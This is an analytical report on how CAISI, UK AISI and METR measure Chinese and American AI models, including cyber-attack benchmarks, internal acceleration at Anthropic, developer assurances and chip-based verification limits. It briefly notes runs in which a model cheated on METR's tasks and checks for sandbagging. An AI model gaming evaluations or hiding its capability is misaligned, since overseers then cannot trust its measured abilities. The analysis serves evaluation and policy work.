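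$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then put the abilities on a scale like chess ratings, on which 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these ratings.

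| Model | CAISI's rating | Odds of success relative to V4 Pro | Chance on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 14 times | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 times | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 times | 43% |

Finally, CAISI plotted the ratings against release dates. V4 Pro was rated close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and CAISI found a similar gap between the American and Chinese trends.

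A lag measured in months can understate a gap in ability because progress is uneven. GPT-5.5, from the same month as V4 Pro, scored 460 points higher. More than half of that gap came from progress since Opus 4.6, which was only about two months old.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on everything from mathematics to hacking. CAISI chose this approach because it is simple and predicts results well. But two models with the same rating can have quite different strengths, so a government worried about one field should look at the scores for that field.

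### Why DeepSeek's figures implied two months

On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's own scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show where the difference comes from.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
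| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% |

V4 Pro was level or slightly ahead in science and mathematics, a little behind on SWE-bench Verified, and 14 to 17 points behind on the last three, for which DeepSeek had not reported results. CAISI's rating weights the five fields equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning benchmark listed, counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined.

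DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model, or the model's training data may have included public test questions. PortBench is unpublished and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions, so V4 Pro's weakness on both is consistent with either explanation. CAISI's agent scaffold might also have been a poor fit for V4 Pro, but that would not explain a 17-point deficit on abstract puzzles.

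CAISI's earlier report on Kimi K2 Thinking suggests that the eight-month figure is less certain than its narrow error bars imply. The earlier report gives scores for GPT-5, the model that V4 Pro supposedly matches, on four benchmarks that also appear in the later report. V4 Pro scored higher on all four: 74 percent against 63 on SWE-bench Verified, 90 against 87 on GPQA, 96 against 92 on SMT 2025 and 97 against 92 on OTIS-AIME. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two reports, which would make the scores hard to compare. If it didn't, the finding that V4 Pro was no better than GPT-5 must come from the remaining benchmarks. On one of those, CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and estimated the full score with the same statistical model.

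A government that tests a rival's products could choose tests that favor its own country's. Announcing the first DeepSeek results, Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". CAISI says in its V4 Pro report that it committed to the set of benchmarks before seeing any results. This answers the charge that it picked tests afterwards, but bias could still enter through the choice of fields and their weights. Keeping tests such as PortBench unpublished prevents DeepSeek from training on them, but also from checking its scores.

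### A fair comparison is not a ceiling

CAISI gave every model the same scaffold and weighted token budget "to ensure comparability". This makes a difference in scores more likely to come from the weights. But the same setup may not elicit every model's abilities equally well. In the coding experiments described earlier, the same scaffold helped one Chinese model and hindered another.

Establishing a ceiling on a model's capability would take much more evidence. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', "likely due to system prompt, scaffolding, and token budget differences". The shortfall was small for Opus 4.6, which scored 79 percent against a published best of 80.8 percent. There is no outside score to compare with V4 Pro's result on a private benchmark.

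The rating scale can show how much an untried scaffold could matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of success on SWE-bench Verified were about 3.3 times as high in the best public scaffold as in a simple one, which equals about 207 points on the scale. If DeepSeek had a private scaffold that raised V4 Pro's odds as much on every benchmark, the model would rate about 1,007, level with Opus 4.6, and its lag would fall from eight months to two. If the same scaffold helped every model equally, the lag would stay at eight months, but all the models would be far more capable than CAISI measured. A factor of 3.3 is probably too large for a model as recent as V4 Pro. The error bar of 28 points describes V4 Pro only in CAISI's scaffold, so it includes none of the uncertainty about other scaffolds.

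British tests show that a comparison between models can stay the same even when a larger token budget raises their measured ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, with earlier closed models on 70 short security tasks. Each model had five attempts per task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When the testers raised the budget to 50 million tokens and used all 96 of their tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same closed models. But the same increase in budget had lengthened the leading models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The smaller budget was therefore enough to rank the models, but an evaluator who used it to estimate a model's limit would have been badly misled.

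Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out price. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, would cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone using V4 Pro could therefore make 71 attempts for the price of one with Opus. Comparing the models on one attempt each may understate what V4 Pro can do for someone who has a fixed sum to spend and a way to check the answers.

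UK AISI acknowledges that its set-up probably slightly underestimates the open models' maximum performance, because it did not tune anything for them. It also can't say why GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. The model may have lacked the security skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long task. A better scaffold would be much more likely to fix the second problem than the first.

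### Kimi K3 and one success in ten

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall cyber rating for K3 is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than their ratings of the other models.

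That benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. But K3 had only one attempt at each task, and 41 failures are compatible with an average success rate of up to 7 percent, so an owner who tries each task many times might still succeed on some.

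K3 made ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with 100 million tokens. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the best models had completed it in 6 or 7 attempts out of 10.

One success in ten attempts proves that the model can do the task with that scaffold and budget, but ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 percent. Under the repeated-attempt formula, someone who keeps trying would have a very different chance of success at the low end of that range than at the high end.

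| Number of attempts | If the true rate is 0.3% | If it is 10% | If it is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 10% | 45% |
| 10 | 3% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9% | 96% | Near certainty |
| 100 | 26% | Near certainty | Near certainty |

At the middle estimate, thirty attempts would almost certainly be enough, and they would cost about $1,400 at the price given for GLM-5.2. The average of 17 steps makes K3 look far behind, but it describes a single attempt, and a patient attacker could make many.

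The table is based on an attacker who can start again. A real network might not allow that, but an attacker who doesn't care which company gets hit can move on to another. The simulated network also has no defenders, does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and contains a route that its designers deliberately put there. The evaluators still concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it initial access.

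The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may explain the weak exploit scores. If so, the weakness is in the model's weights, and a new scaffold would probably do less to fix it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. Evaluators can therefore now run the tests that the hosting had prevented.

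### Later tests and other estimates of the lag

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) kept the statistical method but dropped the abstract-reasoning field and added ExploitBench and a separate trend line for cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Based on those models' release dates, it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity.

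The report also shows how much evaluators depend on help from the developer. Z.ai had published a short prompt asking the model to respond with an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. On a benchmark where GLM-5.2 scored almost 98 percent, even a 5 percent drop would more than triple the number of errors. CAISI also ran a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai appeared to do the same for its customers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the compression had not hurt performance.

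CAISI had access to the models' weights but did not remove their refusal training or test copies from which others had removed it. This probably made little difference to the exploit scores, since GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit tasks in a separate check. The American companies switched off their external safeguards for the capability tests, a kind of cooperation that a rival state has no reason to offer.

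Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, drew more attention. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI researcher Barry estimates that it is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The table lists this estimate alongside the government estimates.

| Model | Source of the estimate | Field | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's figures, as CAISI reads them | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 |
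| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Four fields | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Estimates of one model's lag differ by several months depending on the field and the length of the tasks. All of them put the Chinese models behind, so CAISI's choice of tests probably didn't create the lag. The evidence is mixed on whether the lag is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* described CAISI's V4 Pro report as a claim that Chinese models are losing ground, whereas the British testers found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. The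 lag is a poor basis for a forecast because it can change this much in a year or with a different benchmark.

Other governments run such tests too. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026. China has a programme at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute that launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to involve companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes only tests of Chinese models. A Chinese agency copying CAISI's method could download American open-weight models such as gpt-oss, but it would have to test the strongest American models through an API, where the companies' filters would interfere.

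### What public models reveal about secret ones

Each of these tests sets a lower bound on the capabilities China's developers had at the time. If the public can download a Chinese model that completes The Last Ones, the Chinese state can surely run it too. The tests set no upper bound on what the developers or the state had kept back.

GLM-5.3 shows how quickly such a result can go out of date. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2 and four weeks after CAISI published its assessment of that model, so Z.ai was presumably already training GLM-5.3 during CAISI's tests. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that both versions share a base model of 700 billion weights and that Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further post-training. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports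 that the Japanese evaluation found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's. The extra training makes GLM-5.3 a different bare model, so CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 remains correct. But a government that had treated that result as a limit on what Z.ai could build would have been wrong within weeks.

In this release, the Chinese company Z.ai also held back capability on purpose. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai kept the weights private for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Foreign governments could not download the weights during that time. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, according to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen.

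After the weights were released, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits unaided. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September, about five weeks after the announcement.

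An evaluator testing a secret state system would lack most of what made these tests work: recommended settings, a published prompt worth 5 to 10 percent, and an official GPQA score to show that the weights were running properly. Even if the state handed over the weights, the evaluator would have trouble telling whether a low result meant a weak model or a bad installation.

Nor does the eight-month lag carry over to secret systems, because CAISI compared the best models that each country had released. Suppose American developers' unreleased models are $u$ months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese developers' are $c$ months ahead of theirs. If both countries progress at a steady pace, the lag between the unreleased models is

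$$8 + u - c$$

months. With $u = 4$ and $c = 1$ it is 11 months, and with $u = 1$ and $c = 4$ it is 5. CAISI could rerun its benchmarks with perfect elicitation and learn nothing about either number, since both depend on models that are not in the test.

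## What is known of the systems developers run internally

Nobody outside a government can measure how far its secret models are ahead of its public ones. The closest evidence comes from companies, a few of which have let outsiders study non-public models and records. The gap between the leading American developers' internal systems and their products gives a rough idea of what a state might hold back, because these developers have strong engineers, large data centres and full access to their own weights.

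### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the training compute used in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR never ran the unreleased models, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that it neither asked for nor received access to them. METR could read about the full system but had no weights to test, which is almost the reverse of a verifying state's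 position.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but according to Brinsa it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

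When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, mostly by helping people do research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it was beginning to do so.

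The evidence on how staff use internal models is not very rigorous. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. In informal polls where staff voted with emoji, the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

Even less is known about compute. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on compute allocation, but METR did not verify them in its assessment.

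Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to tell readers where redactions mattered, but readers still have to take much of its conclusion on trust.

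### What an outsider could have worked out

The public models alone were enough to show that AI was improving quickly, but not whether the pace had changed for good. Mowshowitz argues that they are consistent with Anthropic having made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration only from about 1.7 to 1.9, so they were more useful for choosing between explanations than for refining the estimate.

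| METR's finding | Could an outsider with the public models have reached it? |
|---|---|
| Models are improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers | Yes |
| The pace rose after October 2025 and stayed higher | Partly, since a single jump also fits |
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause the rise | No |
| AI now causes most of the acceleration | No, and readers of the assessment cannot check it either |

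Anthropic's publications reveal more about its internal systems than its models do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the figure to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

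A doubling of researchers' output would not double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which capability grows through training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms improve $m$ times as fast while compute grows at its old rate, total progress speeds up by a factor of

$$1 + a(m-1),$$

where $a$ is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. Cotra estimates that doubling total progress requires $m$ to be about 2.5 to 3, which implies that $a$ is between a half and two thirds. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so in this model multiplying their labour by $L$ makes $m$ only $\sqrt{L}$.

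With $L = 2$, $m$ is about 1.4 and total progress speeds up by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. Kwa's inference from published figures therefore supports some acceleration but does not come close to showing that progress had doubled. Cotra thinks doubling would take a labour gain of perhaps 10, partly because new ideas get harder to find. This is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but both numbers are too uncertain for the agreement to mean much.

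Anthropic's public wording also hid how close its research speed-up was to a factor of 2. Its public risk report in August said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which would also fit a factor of 1.2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

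Tests of a public model can be at least as informative as inside information. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own evaluations of the model supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field.

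### Longer tasks and wider error bars

METR also tests public models and published an update two weeks after the Anthropic assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones.

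METR needed the new tasks because models could already complete nearly all of the old ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the result for Opus 4.6: an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, a government could hardly tell whether a model was above or below a 24-hour threshold.

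Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive, partly because people have to complete them too. If two people each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours, the evaluator must pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work before testing any models. Some tasks are also too open-ended for a program to grade. Newsroom America reports that in one of these, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

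An evaluator who needs a person to judge every result cannot run tens of thousands of trials, and so will miss rare successes. Those successes matter less if the system's owner has no automatic way to check answers either.

The trend in time horizons helps translate an internal lead into capability. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR put the recent doubling time at about four months. If an unreleased model is $u$ months ahead of the best public one and that trend holds, its time horizon is

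$$2^{u/4}$$

times as long. A lead of two months would make the horizon about 1.4 times as long, and a lead of four months would double it. METR's longer-run trend had a doubling time of around seven months, at which a four-month lead would multiply the horizon by only 1.5. So the same number of months now hides more capability than it used to.

For most models, outsiders don't know $u$. According to Brinsa, the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees was one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment. Anthropic has published something similar for at least one model, Mythos Preview, in a chart of code output that marks internal access separately from release.

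### Better weights or a better system

This conversion treats a company's internal lead as the result of better weights, but a company can also get better results from the same weights by improving the system around them. Outsiders can separate the two effects for a public model by rerunning it in a different set-up. They can't do this with an unreleased model, so a higher score may reflect a better model, a better system or both.

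METR's finding about training compute only slightly narrows the possible explanations for the gain. The gain could still come from better training methods, which change the model's weights, or from better scaffolds or larger inference budgets, which don't. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress might help show how much each contributed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that a person can direct to do clearly specified research jobs, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI's researchers often run several agent sessions at once. The definition covers the whole system, so meeting it does not show how much of the work the same model could do in one session with a basic scaffold.

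If a developer's internal advantage lies in the weights, a verifying state that receives them closes the gap, but if the advantage lies in parallel agents and huge inference budgets, the state can have the right weights and still fall far short of the developer's internal performance.

The budget gap could be very large. Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford as saying that companies use their AIs with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. This is an offhand estimate, and it may describe a company's total use across thousands of sessions rather than the compute it uses on one task. Only more compute on a single task would extend the kind of capability curve that AISI measured.

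### What METR took on trust from OpenAI

An outside evaluator can ask the developer about the parts of the system that tests don't cover. METR first did this formally for GPT-5, using what its *Progress Report* (2025) calls an assurance checklist. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published later that year, summarizes OpenAI's answers.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated | What METR could check itself |
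|---|---|---|
| The model did its best | Training did not suppress relevant capabilities or directly push the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Its reasoning during the tests, which showed no sign of sandbagging |
| OpenAI had no much better way to run it | OpenAI had shared any internal tools or elicitation methods known to improve performance drastically | Two alternative scaffolds, both apparently worse |
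| The model was no surprising leap | Measured capabilities fitted the growth in effective training compute | The trend in time horizons |
| OpenAI's own evidence agreed with METR's | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results | Benchmark scores that OpenAI shared |

METR says it did not independently verify these statements and assumed they were true. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the published report.

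The second assurance comes closest to answering the question about the full system, but its wording limits what it covers. "Known" excludes methods that OpenAI had not yet tried on this kind of work. "Drastically" could exclude a scaffold that adds ten points, which might be enough to cross a threshold. The assurance also applies to only one date, so OpenAI could have built a much better tool a month later without making the statement false.

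METR could measure other uncertainties. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting as successes the runs in which the model cheated raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither change threatened METR's conclusion that the model posed a low risk, but a false assurance could have, and METR could not have detected one by recalculating.

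To project how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months, METR also assumed that OpenAI could have had a similar model in use internally 60 days before the release. Its worst case, the 97.5th percentile of the projections, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very noisy, and it did not contradict METR's forecast, which was about OpenAI. But the model had nearly reached the level that METR had described as an aggressive projection for OpenAI two months after that release. A verifying state that allowed for a 60-day lead and the previous year's rate of progress could easily have set its limit too low.

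### How close the products are to the internal systems

There is good reason to think that developers gain little advantage from scaffolds they keep private. Companies sell their scaffolds, and a developer that withheld its best coding agent would risk losing customers to a rival. METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat METR's own scaffolds. If those products are close to the best that Anthropic and OpenAI have, this finding suggests that the companies' internal scaffolds weren't much better than METR's. OpenAI's assurance about internal tools supports the same conclusion, at least for late 2025.

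Data on real work inside the companies are also evidence against a large reserve of hidden capability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for internal work with those extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task length is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Any private tools these companies have are not making AI reliable on long, messy jobs.

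Still, those ratios show only that benchmarks overstate performance on ordinary work, which would probably be true of the public products as well. To measure any hidden advantage of the internal system, someone would have to run the same tasks in it and in the public product. METR staff may soon be able to do this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes an arrangement announced in October, under which six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

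The commercial argument is also weaker for the systems a government would worry about most. A company has much less reason to sell a scaffold that helps rivals build better models than one that helps customers write software. Anthropic's explanation for its redactions shows that it holds back information of this kind. A product also has to be cheap enough for customers, whereas a company can spend thousands of dollars on one internal problem if the answer is valuable enough.

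On this evidence, a developer's public product is probably a decent guide to the general-purpose scaffold it uses internally, at least for coding. The product is a worse guide to the inference budget, and its model weights can be several months older than those in internal use.

### How a state programme would differ

A state has no customers, so it lacks the main reason to release a model. Anthropic's competitors and investors push it to sell its models within months, and each release shows outsiders the least it can do. A secret state programme might never release a model, so its lead over the country's public models could keep growing. That lead would grow faster if the state also used its best models to speed up its own research, as Anthropic does.

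Outsiders would have far fewer documents to work from if a government ministry ran the systems. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's internal progress comes from documents the company chose to publish or had to file. According to Cotra, for example, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. A ministry does not file a prospectus, and it can keep its engineers from speaking to evaluators or journalists.

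A secret state programme with a few hundred cleared staff would find faults in its agents more slowly than companies, which learn from large numbers of users where their agents get stuck. Its scaffold might therefore be worse than Claude Code for everyday programming, but it might be much better for the few tasks it was built for, especially if it can draw on data that no company has.

A state could also skip most of this work by taking over a domestic developer's internal system and adding its own tools and computing power. The state's system would then be at least as capable as the company's public models. But the state would start with the company's unreleased weights and any unreleased scaffolds, so even a perfect test of the public product would measure a system several months behind the state's starting point.

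## Proposals for checking a state's scaffolds and computing power

A verifying state that only tests a model has to guess the owner's scaffold, tools and inference budget. Under an arms-control agreement, it might be able to check some of these directly by counting chips, auditing records of what the chips did, or sending people to watch. Researchers have published several designs for such checks. Some of the components exist, but no pair of states has tried any of the designs.

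### How many attempts a stock of chips allows

Suppose an agreement limits a state to 10,000 AI chips. If each chip processes 1,000 tokens a second, the state can process

$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 86{,}400 \approx 860 \text{ billion}$$

tokens a day. That is enough for about 8,600 attempts of 100 million tokens each, the budget AISI allowed for its simulated network attack.

The rate of 1,000 tokens a second is an assumption, and it is far too low for agents. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running models, published token rates measured on AgentX, a benchmark that replays real coding sessions. The table applies those rates to 10,000 chips.

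| Model | Nvidia chip | Tokens per chip per second | Attempts of 100 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 83,000 | 717,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | B300 | 70,000 | 605,000 |
| Kimi K3 | GB300 | 11,800 | 102,000 |

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the limit is 83 times as loose as the first estimate suggested. The measured system had only 12 chips, enough for about 860 attempts a day. vLLM puts the cost of those chips at $27.72 an hour, or about 77 cents per attempt. UK AISI estimated $1.19 per attempt from DeepSeek's advertised prices. That is in the same range, so the rate is plausible.

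These rates count everything the model reads, including text it has read before, as McFadyen and colleagues' budgets do. They don't apply to every kind of work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a benchmark that counts tokens the same way, but its sessions have a mean input of about 27,000 tokens, while the median in AgentX is 142,000. A verifying state that has the tested state's weights can measure the rate for itself, though its software may be slower than the owner's.

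### What a limit on chips leaves open

An owner can spend all of the attempts on one task. Suppose a model completes a task once in 100,000 attempts on average. With 8,600 attempts, the owner has about an 8 percent chance of at least one success, and with 717,000 it has a 99.9 percent chance. To rule out such a success by testing, the verifying state would need more than 40 million failed trials. The extra attempts help only if they are independent and the owner can recognise a correct answer.

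An agreement that limits tokens instead of chips has to define which tokens count. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) notes that chips can reuse stored results for most of the history that an agent resends on each turn. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and the chips can reuse results for over 96 percent of the input. CAISI's weighted count gives reused input very little weight, so a 100-million-token attempt of this kind comes to about 3 million. Without a definition, the limit could therefore be off by a factor of thirty. The owner could also rewrite its scaffold to reread less and fit more work under the same limit.

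Each chip also produces more tokens over time. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark, NVIDIA reports that better software alone raised the rate for the model DeepSeek-R1 from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens per second on each GB300 chip within six months. In the earlier round, NVIDIA listed a rate of 556 for the older H200, so 10,000 GB300s could do the work of about 50,000 H200s. For the next generation, Vera Rubin, NVIDIA lists about 16,400 tokens per second for each chip, compared with 9,400 for each GB300 on the same model. A limit would have to specify the type of chip, and the states would have to lower it regularly to keep the number of attempts constant.

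A limit of 10,000 chips barely restricts the length of a single attempt. In the 12-chip system, 256 agents shared the hardware and each processed an average of about 3,900 tokens a second, most of which were reread tokens. At that speed, an attempt of 100 million tokens takes about seven hours and one of a billion takes about three days.

Speeding up a single agent reduces the total output of the chips that run it. In one set-up described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200. The fastest set-up that SemiAnalysis tested reached about 500 tokens a second for one user, on an eight-chip server handling one request at a time. An agent writing non-stop at that speed would produce about 1.3 billion tokens in a month. Ten thousand more chips would not make it write faster, so the length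 of a single chain of reasoning is limited by time rather than by the number of chips. The extra chips could, however, run subagents on separate parts of the task.

The limit also depends on the verifying state knowing about every chip. A thousand undeclared chips would allow 72,000 more attempts a day, and even a dozen would allow 860.

### Thresholds on training compute

Existing laws mostly count the computing power used to train a model, not the power used to run it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, and California's AI safety law uses a threshold of $10^{26}$. These thresholds let regulators concentrate on the few models likely to be the most capable.

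Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that inference compute weakens the link between training and capability. He cites an estimate that ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much training compute. In his example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with $10^{27}$. Under the estimate he cites, those four tenfold increases would be worth between $3^4 = 81$ and $10^4 = 10{,}000$ times as much training compute. The model could therefore perform like one trained with anything from about $8 \times 10^{25}$ to $10^{28}$ operations, a range entirely above the EU threshold.

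Few owners of a model could afford to use 10,000 times the compute on every task. Ord expects the danger to come first from someone who multiplies the compute by a very large factor, such as 100,000, on a small number of important tasks. A state with a few military or intelligence problems fits that description better than a company with millions of customers.

Ord himself gives several good reasons to keep training thresholds. Performance often levels off after a few tenfold increases in inference compute, and getting past that point takes considerable research. Models trained with more compute also benefit from more inference compute, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. A training threshold is therefore still a reasonable way to choose which models to test first, but it is a poor guide to what a state can do with a model below it.

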